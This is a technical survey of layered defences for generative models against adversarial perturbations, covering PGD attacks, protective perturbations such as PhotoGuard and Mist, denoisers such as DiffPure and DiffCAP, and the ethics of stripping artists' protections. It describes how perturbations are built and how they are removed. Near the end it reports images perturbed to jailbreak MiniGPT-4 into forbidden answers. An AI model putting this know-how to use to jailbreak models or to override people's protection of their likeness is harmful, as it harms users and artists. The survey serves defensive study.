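# Layered defences for generative models: combining input denoising, latent purification and detection of perturbed inputs

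## How perturbed inputs disrupt generative models, and what each of three layers does

A generative model produces new images, sound or text, often from material that a user supplies, such as a photograph to edit, a picture to describe, or a few portraits from which to learn a face. A perturbation is a small change added to an input on purpose to alter what a model does with it. It can spoil the result even when a person looking at the picture notices nothing. An image editor may return a distorted scene, and a captioning system may describe an object that is not there.

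Engineers have three main ways to defend a model without retraining it, and often propose to combine them. Input denoising alters the pixels or waveform to remove the perturbation before the model receives them. Latent purification corrects the model's compressed representation of the input (the latent) until it resembles the latent of an unperturbed input. A detector scores how likely an input is to be perturbed. How much each defence can achieve depends on where in the model the damage occurs.

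### An image inside a latent diffusion model

Most open image generators, including the widely used Stable Diffusion, are latent diffusion models. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, the paper behind the protection tool PhotoGuard, set out the pipeline. An encoder E turns an image x into a latent z₀ = E(x). The model then mixes in random noise over T steps,

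zₜ₊₁ = aₜzₜ + bₜnₜ,

where nₜ is fresh Gaussian noise and the numbers aₜ and bₜ set the proportions. A neural network, here the noise-removing network, has learned to predict the noise from the noisy latent, the step number and a text prompt. Its training loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the true noise. Applied step after step, the network yields a clean latent, and a decoder D turns that latent back into a picture. Generation from text alone starts from pure noise. An edit starts from the noised latent of the user's photograph, so an error by the encoder passes into everything that follows.

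Small perturbations can also greatly change the encoder's output. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, from which the model samples the latent. In *PID*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2024) perturbed portraits to shift either the mean or the variance, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them. Even with small pixel changes, the gap in variance between clean and perturbed images could reach about 2¹². Shifting the mean mostly ruined texture, and the fine-tuned model's pictures looked covered in heavy noise. Shifting the variance kept the model from learning the face. A face-based score of similarity to the training photographs fell from 0.480 to 0.329, compared with 0.479 under random noise of the same size.

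The noise-removing network is much harder to disturb than the encoder. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) bypassed the encoder by altering latents directly, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them. The model's pictures differed little from what the altered latents decoded to, and lacked the severe distortion that ordinary attacks cause. The researchers also tested a diffusion model that works on pixels and has no encoder. The disturbance was small in the first half of the network, grew partway through the second half, where the network scales its internal representation back up to full size, and shrank again before the output. These experiments were small, but they fit the finding in *PID* that much of a latent diffusion model's fragility is in its encoder.

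### An image inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and text and generates text. In LLaVA, a common research model, a vision encoder called CLIP converts the picture into numerical features, a projection layer translates these into the format of word tokens, and a language model writes the answer one token at a time. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the loss for an answer y, given image x and prompt p, as

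L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, p).

An untargeted attack raises this loss for the correct answer, while a targeted attack lowers it for a sentence the attacker has chosen. Both work in practice. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which subtle changes to a picture made models produce a preset caption or a wrong answer about it.

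*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports a comparison in which changes of at most 1/255 per pixel cut CLIP's accuracy at naming pet breeds from 87.4% to 1.0%. CLIP was tested on its own and only chose among labels, so this is a classification result, but many systems that generate text use the same kind of encoder.

A corrupted encoding does not always reach the final text. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced a perturbation through the model Qwen2.5-VL. They perturbed 200 photographs to elicit the caption "A coconut." and recorded how highly the word "coconut" ranked in the vocabulary of 152,064 tokens at each stage. At the point where the picture enters the language model, the word ranked higher than it did for the unperturbed picture, by an average of 5,724 places for the 38 images where the attack succeeded and 3,619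 places for a sample of the 153 that resisted it. The two groups diverged only inside the language model. By its last layer, the word was still 3,754 places higher than for the unperturbed picture in the first group, but 1,580 places lower in the resistant group.

Arokiaraj and his co-authors conclude that defences confined to the pixels or the encoder are likely to fall short, because the language model determines the outcome. Their evidence is thin for so broad a claim, since they tested one model with one caption and reported correlations without an intervention. They also found that once the word "A" was in place, "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for every image, clean or perturbed. They treat this as a constant of the architecture, but it could equally point to a fault in the measurement. Malik and colleagues found that random transformations of the image alone raised an undefended model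 from near-zero performance under attack to about the level of specially hardened models, provided that the attacker did not anticipate them. Both groups agree on where the corruption enters, and if a defence removes most of it there, the language model has less left to amplify.

### What a perturbation is and how an attacker finds it

Formally, the perturbed input is x′ = x + δ, where δ must stay within a limit:

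‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the budget. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 levels. Some papers give the budget as a decimal such as 0.05, which means about 13 levels if the software scales pixels from 0 to 1, and about 6 if it scales them from −1 to 1. Comparing budgets from different papers therefore requires knowing the scale each one uses.

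To find δ, the attacker chooses a quantity to raise or lower, such as the loss for a caption. The gradient of that quantity shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would move the quantity in the desired direction. The attacker shifts every pixel by a small step accordingly, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats with a new gradient. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Salman and colleagues ran 200 steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 16/255.

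How much a perturbation disrupts a model depends mostly on its direction. Salman's team compared edits of protected photographs with edits of the originals using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are. Random noise gave a distance of 82.6, while perturbations of the same strength gave 130.6 when aimed at the encoder and 167.6 when aimed at the whole generation process.

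### Kinds of perturbation against image generators

Researchers group these perturbations by the part of the model they are designed to mislead, as *DCT-Shield* (2025) does for earlier methods. Nearly all the well-known examples are protective perturbations, which artists or other people add to their own images to stop models from learning from or editing them.

PhotoGuard's encoder attack searches for the perturbation δ that minimises ‖E(x + δ) − z‖², where z is the latent of an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey one. The generator then works from something close to a grey image, but it still follows the prompt. For example, when a photograph of two men is edited with a request for a wedding, the result shows two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws. PID, proposed by Li and colleagues, also targets the encoder but disturbs both the mean and the variance of the latent. Because the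 encoder never receives the text, the protection does not depend on guessing the prompt that will be used later. Protections computed with a particular prompt are less effective when the later prompt differs. For one such method, the likeness score rose from 0.277 to 0.387 when the fine-tuning prompt was different, which means that the model had learned more of the face.

AdvDM, introduced in *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), targets the noise-removing network. It perturbs an image to raise the network's training loss on it, which makes the image improbable under the model. Because that loss is an average over random noise, AdvDM draws a new noise sample at every step of the search. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) raises the same loss while imitating the training it is meant to disrupt, DreamBooth, which fine-tunes an image generator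 on a few pictures of one subject. Its best version alternates between fine-tuning a stand-in model and updating the perturbation against it. Both methods are classed as attacks on the noise-removing network because of the loss they raise, but their gradients also pass through the encoder. Experiments by Yang and colleagues on altered latents suggest that much of the attacks' effect comes from the encoder.

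*Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) combines the encoder loss and the loss on the noise-removing network in a weighted sum, with a budget of 17/255. Liang and Wu tested the losses separately and combined on paintings by Van Gogh and measured precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the originals. Against textual inversion, which learns a new word for the subject and leaves the model's weights alone, the loss on the noise-removing network was enough to lower precision from 0.90 to 0.02. Against DreamBooth, which changes the weights, precision was 0.38 with that loss, 0.26 with the encoder loss and 0.04 with one weighted combination of the two. But after the images were cropped and resized, precision under textual inversion was 0.80 with the same combination and 0.18 with the loss on the noise-removing network alone.

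In *MetaCloak*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) address that weakness against ordinary image processing by applying random transformations to the image during the search, so that only a perturbation that survives them scores well. They also compute the perturbation against a pool of stand-in models at different stages of training, to avoid fitting the quirks of a single model. The result disrupted training on Replicate, an online service whose internals they could not inspect.

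### One query or a poisoned training set

A perturbation in a single query acts on a model whose weights are fixed, so it can spoil one caption or one edit but does not affect the next user's request. Liu and colleagues stress that perturbed fine-tuning data works differently, by leading the model to learn false associations. These persist in the weights and affect every later picture. The attacker also faces a harder, two-level problem, because the perturbation should do the most damage to a model that does not yet exist and that will adapt to the perturbed images.

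Clean images in a training set also dilute the effect of perturbed ones, which cannot happen in a query with a single image. Van Le and colleagues fine-tuned models on four photographs of a person and varied how many were perturbed. A face detector found no face in 63% of the generated pictures when all four photographs were perturbed, 29% when two were, 8% when one was, and 7% when none were. A defender who cleans training data can take minutes over each image and need not clean every one perfectly, whereas a captioning service must answer at once and has only one image to work with.

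### How much the attacker knows

In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box settings lie between the two. Van Le's team, for example, use the term for a protector who does not know which version of the generator, or which prompt, the other party will use. Usage varies, so the label alone does not establish what the attacker can access. Malik and colleagues call their test of random transformations black-box, although the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and lacks only the processing applied when the model runs.

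An attacker may need to know only one component of a model to disrupt it. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes an attacker with full access to only the vision encoder. Many products share an open encoder, so an image prepared against the public copy can work against any system built on it.

Transfer to unfamiliar systems is much less certain for image editors. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) computed PhotoGuard and other existing protections on an open editor, then submitted the protected images to three commercial editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The protections degraded the open model's edits but very rarely worked on the commercial systems. Finding a perturbation by trial and error on a closed editor would take thousands of requests and cost more than $50 an image. A defence may therefore look strong only because the perturbation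 would not have worked on the tested model anyway. It may also look strong because the attacker did not know about it. Testing with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets the whole defended system, guards against this second error.

### Whose defence it is

The person who perturbs a vision-language model's input is usually an attacker who wants a false answer, while the operator and users want a truthful one. With image generators, it is often a painter or the subject of a photograph, who adds the perturbation to protect their work or likeness. A defence that removes it then helps someone else train on that work or edit that face.

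The case for protection starts with artists' lack of other ways to keep their work out of training. Liang and colleagues observe that artists may forbid this use but have no technology to enforce the ban and little money for lawsuits. Copyright does not protect their style, because it covers only a specific expression, according to legal commentary reported by the University of Cambridge. The harm is more direct for private individuals, whose pictures, in the case Van Le's group consider, can be forged from a few photographs found online. On this view, using a purifier overrides a person's refusal, and Yang's group describe purification as exposing images again to malicious forgery. Demand for protection is large, with almost nine million combined downloads of Glaze and NightShade, two tools for artists.

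To people who train models, perturbed images are contaminated data. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion*, by Zheng, Xie and colleagues, describes the perturbations as attacks that corrupt learning and waste computing resources, and points out that real training sets mix perturbed and clean images. A trainer with full rights to the images may still encounter perturbed ones, and no one can tell from the pixels whether the perturbation was meant to protect a portrait or sabotage a model. Some people who break protections also claim to act for artists. LightShed detects and strips such perturbations, and its developers present it as a call for better tools, since a false sense of safety is a risk.

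Both positions can be right about different cases, because the dispute depends on consent, which measuring image quality cannot establish. The protectors concede the technical weakness. Salman's team wrote in 2023 that cropping, filters or rotation might defeat their method and that no perturbation would be sure to work on future models. They proposed a partly political remedy in which developers should offer the protection themselves and build later models so that it still works.

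### Measuring the damage

Studies of faces often use two measures from Van Le and colleagues. The face detection failure rate is the share of generated pictures in which a face detector finds no face. Identity similarity is measured on the remaining pictures. A face-recognition network turns each detected face into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity between that vector and the average vector for the person's real photographs. A protector wants a high failure rate and low similarity, while a trainer wants the reverse, so the same number counts as success in one paper and failure in another.

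Neither the face-detection failure rate nor identity similarity is enough alone. In one of Van Le's tests, the detector missed only 7% of faces, about as few as without protection, but identity similarity was only 0.15. The generated faces were clear but showed somebody else. The paper gives no unprotected comparison for that pairing of prompts. Models trained on clean photographs do not reach zero failures or perfect similarity, so results should not be judged against those values. Zheng and colleagues measured the following on the CelebA-HQ set of celebrity portraits, using DreamBooth for training and no cleaning.

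| Perturbation | Aimed at | Face detection failure rate | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| PID | Encoder | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Noise-removing network | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Mist | Both | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| MetaCloak | Noise-removing network, hardened against transformations | 0.73 | 0.03 |

Mist has little effect on this test, so a defence that appears to stop it here has accomplished little. In the Mist paper's experiments, however, Mist ruined imitations of Van Gogh.

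The usual measure of caption similarity is CIDEr, which compares a generated caption with several written by people and gives more weight to distinctive phrases than to common ones. For edited images, Salman and colleagues use CLIP to compare the picture with the prompt, again by cosine similarity. A low value means the edit did not follow the request. Exact-match scores are riskier because an attack that doesn't produce its target sentence word for word counts as a failure, even if the caption has become wrong in some other way.

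### Why a generator needs more than a classifier does, and the case for layers

Much of the work on removing perturbations concerns classifiers, and its results only partly carry over to generative models. If cleaning blurs a cat's fur but the classifier still labels it "cat", the defence counts as a success. But an image-editing model has to return the same cat with its markings, and a model fine-tuned on smoothed portraits learns smoothed skin. According to Zheng's group, a defence for a classifier keeps one answer constant, while a defence for a generator must preserve the quality and meaning of the entire output. Vision-language models sit in between, since they can still caption a picture that has lost texture but can't reliably answer a question about its small print.

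Each layer falls short of this stricter standard. Input denoising does not fully remove the perturbation's effect. Zheng's group cleaned the portraits with a standard diffusion-based denoiser, which adds noise to an image and is then meant to remove it together with the perturbation. Models trained on the denoised portraits still had face detection failure rates of 0.24 for PID and 0.54 for MetaCloak, compared with 0.09 for clean data. Van Le's group found that after blurring or JPEG compression, face detection recovered almost fully at some settings, but a general image quality score stayed poor. They did not process clean photographs in the same way, so some of that loss may come from the blurring and compression.

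Latent purification can use the distribution of latents the generator has learned, but it must start from the encoder's output. If the perturbation has moved that output far from the true image's latent, as PID does, purification may produce a plausible latent for the wrong image. A detector doesn't change the image, but it can reject an input or send it for denoising or purification. It will sometimes flag clean inputs and miss perturbed ones.

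Combining the layers should help if they fail on different inputs. Denoising first would give the encoder a better image, so purification would only have to correct what remains of the perturbation. A detector could act as a gate, using its score to decide which further layers an input goes through, so that clean images do not lose detail to unnecessary cleaning. But if one perturbation defeats both the denoiser and the purifier, adding the purifier takes more computation and removes more detail for little gain.

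Each layer also gives an attacker a new target. Yang and colleagues argue that someone who perturbs images to protect them needs to disrupt only one step, either the cleaning or the fine-tuning. They designed a perturbation against the denoiser and found this harder than attacking Stable Diffusion, because the denoiser had no fragile encoder and was not trained on the perturbed images. The perturbation mostly altered fine detail and left the overall structure of the picture intact.

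## Denoising the input

Input denoising happens before the encoder can amplify a perturbation. It is difficult mainly because perturbations consist largely of fine detail, as does much of what users want to keep, such as hair, brushwork and small print. Methods range from filters that run in a hundredth of a second to image generators with billions of parameters, and the methods that need more compute do not always preserve more detail.

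### Blur, JPEG compression and smoothing

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A perturbation that alternates between brighter and darker from one pixel to the next mostly cancels out, but one that varies slowly across the image remains.

Even blurring can undo some protective perturbations. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need …*, tested it on UnGANable, which protects portraits from face editors built on generative adversarial networks. These editors must first reconstruct the face, and UnGANable makes the reconstruction look like someone else. Among portraits where the protection had worked, a blur three pixels wide made the reconstruction match the original person in 63% of cases. However, two invisible watermarks remained fully detectable at every blur width tested.

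JPEG compression splits an image into 8×8-pixel blocks, rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the weight of each pattern to a multiple of a preset step. The steps are larger for finer patterns, so many faint details round to zero. A perturbation disappears if it leaves the rounded weights unchanged, but a larger one can shift a weight to a different multiple and survive.

That may be why JPEG fails so abruptly as the perturbation budget grows. In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) placed a trainable version of JPEG in front of LLaVA and had the model caption 500 COCO photographs. On clean images, the CIDEr score was 115.5 without any defence and 113.3 with JPEG, which took about 0.01 seconds per image. On perturbed images, the score with JPEG was 106.4 at a budget of 2/255, 77.2 at 4/255 and 5.0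 at 16/255.

Total-variation smoothing looks for an image u that minimises

½‖u − x′‖² + λ·TV(u),

where x′ is the perturbed input and TV(u) adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The first term keeps u close to the input, while the second penalises fluctuation. One sharp edge adds no more to the penalty than a gradual slope of the same height, so edges survive better than they do under blur. Repeated small fluctuations add a great deal. Skin, fabric and paint are full of them, so a large λ turns texture into flat patches. The calculation takes many iterations but needs no neural network.

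A bilateral filter protects edges differently, by averaging only neighbours of similar colour. A neighbour that differs by d levels receives the weight exp(−d²/2s²), where s is the tolerance. If s is 30 levels and the perturbation budget is 8/255, the perturbation can make two equal neighbours differ by at most 16 levels. Their weight is still 87%, so the filter averages most of the difference away. Across an edge of 100 levels, the weight is 0.4%, so the edge stays sharp. The filter also removes wrinkles and film grain fainter than the tolerance.

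Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, apply a bilateral filter several times and then a guided filter. The guided filter recovers structure by making each small area of the output a linear function of a guide image, in this case the perturbed photograph itself. Both filters come with the free software library OpenCV and require no knowledge of machine learning.

### DiffPure and the noise it adds

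Unlike a filter, a diffusion model has learned from clean images what faces or streets look like. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed using such a model to clean inputs in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Their method, DiffPure, adds a moderate amount of noise to the input, then runs the model's noise-removing steps to produce a clean image.

Each noising step shrinks the image slightly and adds fresh Gaussian noise:

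xₜ = √αₜ·xₜ₋₁ + √(1−αₜ)·nₜ,

where αₜ is just below 1. Starting from an image x, two steps give

x₂ = √(α₁α₂)·x + √(α₂(1−α₁))·n₁ + √(1−α₂)·n₂.

The variances of independent Gaussian noises add up, so the two noise terms behave like a single one with variance α₂(1−α₁) + 1 − α₂ = 1 − α₁α₂. The same happens at every further step. Writing ᾱ for the product α₁α₂…αₜ gives

xₜ = √ᾱ·x + √(1−ᾱ)·ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. One calculation therefore reaches any noise level. If the input is x + δ, the perturbation shrinks by the same factor as the picture:

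xₜ = √ᾱ·x + √ᾱ·δ + √(1−ᾱ)·ε.

Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, a range of 2, so a perturbation budget of 11/255 becomes 2 × 11/255 = 0.086. At ᾱ = 0.9, roughly the level that Nie and colleagues used for small CIFAR-10 images, the perturbation shrinks to 0.082 per value. The noise has a standard deviation of √0.1 = 0.316, almost four times as much, and hides the perturbation in any single pixel.

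Over the whole image, however, the perturbation is much larger than the noise along the perturbation's direction. A 256×256 colour image has 196,608 values. If the perturbation changes all of them by the full budget, its total length after shrinking is 0.082 × √196,608, or about 36. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so its standard deviation along the perturbation's direction is still 0.316. The perturbation is therefore about 115 standard deviations long. To reduce that to one standard deviation, ᾱ would have to fall to about 0.0007, which would leave almost nothing of the picture.

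The noise alone does not erase the perturbation, so removal depends on what the reverse steps regenerate. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the image, the sampler subtracts part of it, and DiffPure adds a little fresh noise. The network has no information about δ. Its noise estimate can include parts of the perturbation that look unlike natural texture, which the model then replaces with generated texture, but parts that resemble real content can remain. For the same reason, the model may replace faint but real texture with something more typical.

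Nie's group proved two results about the noise level. The first is that the distributions of clean and perturbed images move steadily closer as noise increases, though they need not be close at the levels used in practice. The second is an upper limit on the distance between the cleaned image x̂ and the original, which holds with high probability:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁·√((1−ᾱ)/ᾱ) + C₂·½ ln(1/ᾱ).

C₁ depends on the number of pixel values and C₂ on the network. Both terms containing ᾱ grow with the noise, so the bound is lowest when the method adds no noise and leaves the perturbation untouched. The inequality therefore describes the risk to the content, and only experiments can show that cleaning works.

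Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure only as a defence for classifiers. On ImageNet photographs, an attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%. With DiffPure, accuracy was 67.0% when the attacker ignored the cleaner, close to the 67.8% on clean images that had gone through it. When the attacker also computed gradients through the cleaner, accuracy fell to 40.9%, and later re-evaluations with stronger attacks have lowered DiffPure's results further. On CIFAR-10, removing the fresh noise from the reverse steps slightly raised accuracy on clean images but reduced accuracy under an adaptive attack from 70.6% to 39.9%.

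DiffPure is slow because every reverse step runs a large network. With the ImageNet settings, Nie's group needed 17 seconds per image on a V100 graphics processor, while the classifier alone took 0.06 seconds. Fu and colleagues needed 2.3 seconds on newer hardware with coarser steps. The method also works poorly against perturbations that shift colours. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes a version of DiffPure for sound that uses a diffusion model for waveforms.

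### GrIDPure for large images

Many diffusion models that work on pixels accept only one image size, often 256×256. Shrinking a larger photograph to fit would discard detail before the cleaning even began. GrIDPure, as Chen and colleagues describe it, cuts the image into overlapping patches of 256×256 pixels, runs DiffPure on each with little noise, and averages the overlaps. It then blends the result x̃ᵢ with the previous version xᵢ,

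xᵢ₊₁ = (1−γ)·x̃ᵢ + γ·xᵢ,

and repeats the whole procedure. Low noise preserves structure, and repetition compensates for the weak effect of a single pass.

The blending weight γ sets how much of the old image, including any remaining perturbation, carries over into the new one. Even if the denoiser removed the perturbation completely on every pass, a γ of 0.1 would leave a tenth of it after the first pass and a hundredth after the second. Computation grows quickly with image size. A 512×512 image needs four patches without overlap, or nine if neighbouring patches overlap by half, and every pass has to clean all of them.

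### General image-to-image models as denoisers

An image-to-image model takes a picture and a written instruction and returns an altered picture. Pleimling and colleagues used such models as denoisers without further training, with instructions like "Denoise the image". Their open models included Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), with 2 billion parameters, and FLUX, with 12 billion. Both are latent diffusion models, so they add noise to the latent. A strength setting controls how much noise they add, from 0 (none) to 1 (enough to lose the picture completely). The output is an ordinary image, which the operator passes to the protected model.

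On the portraits protected by UnGANable, SD3 restored a matching face in 78% of cases, compared with 63% for blur and 48% for DiffPure. SD3 also changed the portraits less than DiffPure did. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how close two images are, was 31.5 dB for SD3, 32.4 dB for blur and 25.8 dB for DiffPure.

The test setup favours SD3. Pleimling's group reported the best of eight instructions, and the success rate ranged from 63% to 78% depending on the wording, so the worst instruction did no better than blur. Even the best instruction added little here, since the best model without one reached 77%. The group also tried SD3 at strengths from 0.025 upwards, but always ran DiffPure with at least 200 steps. On the usual schedule of 1,000 steps, 200 steps is twice the depth that Nie and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. A shallower DiffPure might have preserved more of each face.

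Pleimling and colleagues also cleaned 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them using DreamBooth. They then used CLIP to classify the generated pictures among 40 styles. Without cleaning, Van Gogh's style, post-impressionism, was among CLIP's top three predictions for 1.3% of the pictures. The figure was 48.2% after cleaning with INSIGHT, a specialised remover, and 74.6% after cleaning with FLUX. With FLUX, however, the style came first for only 4.1% of the pictures. There is no result for unprotected paintings, so it is unclear how much of the style the model could have learned at best.

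Pleimling's group credit part of this success to the encoder, arguing that compression discards small perturbations. That is hard to reconcile with evidence that the encoder is the most fragile part of a latent diffusion model. A likely explanation is that Mist's perturbations target Stable Diffusion's encoder, while FLUX has a different one. The tests on Mist included no denoiser that shared an encoder with the model under attack. Until one is tested, it is safer to use a denoiser whose encoder differs from the protected model's.

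More capable models can also redraw the input. In a small user study, Pleimling and colleagues compared pictures from generators trained on different cat photographs. In more than 80% of 20 pairs, participants found that the generator trained on Mist-protected photographs cleaned by OpenAI's GPT-4o produced a more fitting cat than the one trained on unperturbed photographs. Redrawing suits a trainer who wants attractive cats in general, but it is a failure when an image editor must return one particular cat. Commercial services also add practical problems. In another test, GPT-4o's content filter refused 9 of 100 harmless images.

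A protector can try to design perturbations that withstand denoising. Pleimling's group included an image-to-image model in the search for UnGANable perturbations, then cleaned the new portraits with the same model. The face was still recoverable in 14 of 17 cases. However, their search had stalled after a few iterations, so a better optimisation method might produce perturbations that survive cleaning more often.

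### Choosing the strength

Adding too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while adding too much changes the image's content. In the classifier tests by Nie and colleagues, accuracy under attack rose and then fell as the noise increased, while accuracy on clean images fell throughout. The best noise level also depended on the kind of perturbation. On a scale from 0 (the original image) to 1 (pure noise), it was 0.075 for perturbations that could change each pixel only by a limited amount and 0.15 for those that distorted the image's geometry.

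The acceptable loss depends on the task. For celebrity portraits, Nie's group went as far as a depth of 0.5, where, on the usual schedule, ᾱ is about 0.08 and the noise has more than three times the weight of the picture. After denoising, a classifier could still tell with 93.8% accuracy whether the person in an unperturbed portrait wore glasses. For smiles, which depend on subtler detail, accuracy was 87.6%. Both classifiers can be right even if the denoised face no longer belongs to the same person, so a depth that works for them could be useless for a portrait editor.

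Image generators can need much gentler settings. For UnGANable, Pleimling and colleagues found that a strength of 0.025 restored more faces than 0.05 and gave better image quality. Removing an invisible watermark required a higher strength. Raising FLUX's strength from 0.05 to 0.25 cut the watermark's detection rate from 98% to 0.2%, but also lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 32.4 to 25.9 decibels.

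Some methods try to avoid the trade-off by adding a lot of noise and then steering the reverse steps towards the input, as *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* describes. But the input still contains the perturbation, so strong steering may bring it back.

The operator has to choose the denoising strength by testing on their own task. They can perturb a sample of typical inputs at the largest budget expected, raise the strength until the protected model's output stops improving, and measure how much output quality drops on clean inputs at that setting. They should score the final caption, answer or edit, because a cleaned image can look close to the original and still be missing a word needed to answer a question.

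### DiffCAP: a separate depth for each image

Using one noise depth for every image is a compromise, because images need different amounts of cleaning. Fu and colleagues' DiffCAP instead chooses the depth for each image. A CLIP encoder first turns the input into an embedding, a list of numerical features. DiffCAP then raises the depth by 0.01, encodes the noisier image, and calculates the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the previous one. It repeats these steps until the similarity reaches 0.96. A diffusion model then removes the noise, starting from that depth.

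Fu's group calibrated the threshold on 100 pairs of clean and perturbed images. They added noise to both images in each pair, step by step, and recorded how similar consecutive embeddings were. They stopped when the similarities for clean and perturbed images were statistically indistinguishable, and used the average for the clean images as the threshold. Larger calibration sets and different random samples gave thresholds of 0.958 ± 0.003. The threshold was 0.95 for colour photographs from ImageNet and 0.97 for black-and-white sketches.

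The following results are for attacks on LLaVA, a generative model, by an attacker who knew nothing about the cleaning. The text questions are about writing in a picture, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives the time taken to clean one image, measured with a different vision-language model.

| Cleaning | Captions (CIDEr), clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Text questions (%), clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds |
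|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | – |
| Trainable JPEG | 113.3 | 106.4 | 77.2 | 34.6 | 27.2 | 21.1 | 0.01 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 108.4 | 105.0 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 119.6 | 116.9 | 28.3 | 29.0 | 28.9 | 1.1 |

Cleaning with a diffusion model does little harm to captions but damages small print. On clean images with text, LLaVA loses 44% of its correct answers after DiffPure, 24% after DiffCAP and only 7% after JPEG compression, which also beats DiffPure at the smaller budget. A service that mostly reads signs or documents would therefore lose many correct answers by running every image through a diffusion model, which is one reason to clean only the inputs that a detector flags. DiffCAP's apparent improvement of captions for clean photographs is probably not real, since cleaning lowered the score from 125.9 to 122.2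 in another test by Fu and colleagues, on 100 photographs.

Much of DiffCAP's lead over DiffPure in captioning comes from adding less noise. With DiffPure at a fixed depth of 0.075, DiffCAP led by 11.2 points at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and by 11.9 at 4/255. When Fu's group reduced DiffPure's depth to 0.020, the lead shrank to 5.2 and 5.9 points. But at 8/255, DiffPure trailed DiffCAP by 18.2 points at the 0.020 depth and by 11.7 at 0.075. An adjustable depth is therefore most useful when the operator does not know the perturbation budget.

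Yet the stopping rule does not fully solve that problem. For perturbation budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues imposed a minimum depth of 0.04 to ensure enough cleaning, so the rule evidently stopped too early on some images. An operator who cannot rule out large perturbations would have to apply the minimum to every input and accept more damage to clean ones. With the minimum in place, DiffCAP outperformed DiffPure at 16/255, with LLaVA caption scores of 109.7 and 100.0 respectively.

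The theory behind DiffCAP does not explain why it works at such shallow depths. Fu's group prove that, with enough noise, a classifier's most likely answer for a perturbed image is the same as for the clean one. The amount required depends on the perturbation's total length and on how reliably the classifier recognises the clean image under noise. If a perturbation changes every value of a 256×256 image by 2/255, and the classifier is right 99.9% of the time under noise, the theorem requires a depth of about 0.42 on the schedule used in the experiments. DiffCAP typically stops well below 0.075, so the reverse steps must account for much of the defence's effect, as with DiffPure.

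Fu and colleagues also tested DiffCAP against an attacker who knew about it, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 images per dataset. LLaVA's caption score with DiffCAP was 114.9 under this attack, compared with 122.2 on clean images. The attack was fairly crude because it computed gradients as if DiffCAP returned its input unchanged and averaged over only three random runs. Nie and colleagues averaged over 20 in their classifier tests.

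DiffCAP also helped against perturbations designed to make a model break its rules. In a test by Fu's group on MiniGPT-4, another vision-language model, perturbed images led to forbidden answers for 24 of 40 harmful requests. Cleaning the images reduced this to 14, slightly below the 16 for an unperturbed image, so it removed the perturbation's effect but not the model's existing tendency to answer harmful requests.

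### Cleaning photographs before personalised generation

In *Fragile by Design*, Chen and colleagues protected portraits with four methods, cleaned them, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth. They tested Anti-DreamBooth, SimAC, which concentrates on the denoising steps where a perturbation does the most damage, and DisDiff, which disrupts the link between the prompt and the picture. The fourth method, HF-ADB, puts stronger perturbations into fine detail, but it offered almost no protection even before cleaning.

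The table gives the face detection failure rate, followed by identity similarity, for one person and the prompt "a dslr portrait of sks person", where "sks" is a made-up word that stands for the person. Training on unprotected photographs gave a failure rate of 0.13 and a similarity of 0.44.

| Cleaning before training | Anti-DreamBooth | SimAC | DisDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 / 0.19 | 1.00 / – | 0.87 / 0.21 |
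| Bilateral and guided filters | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.13 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.47 |
| DiffPure | 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.23 / 0.48 | 0.23 / 0.45 |
| GrIDPure | 0.20 / 0.41 | 0.30 / 0.44 | 0.13 / 0.48 |

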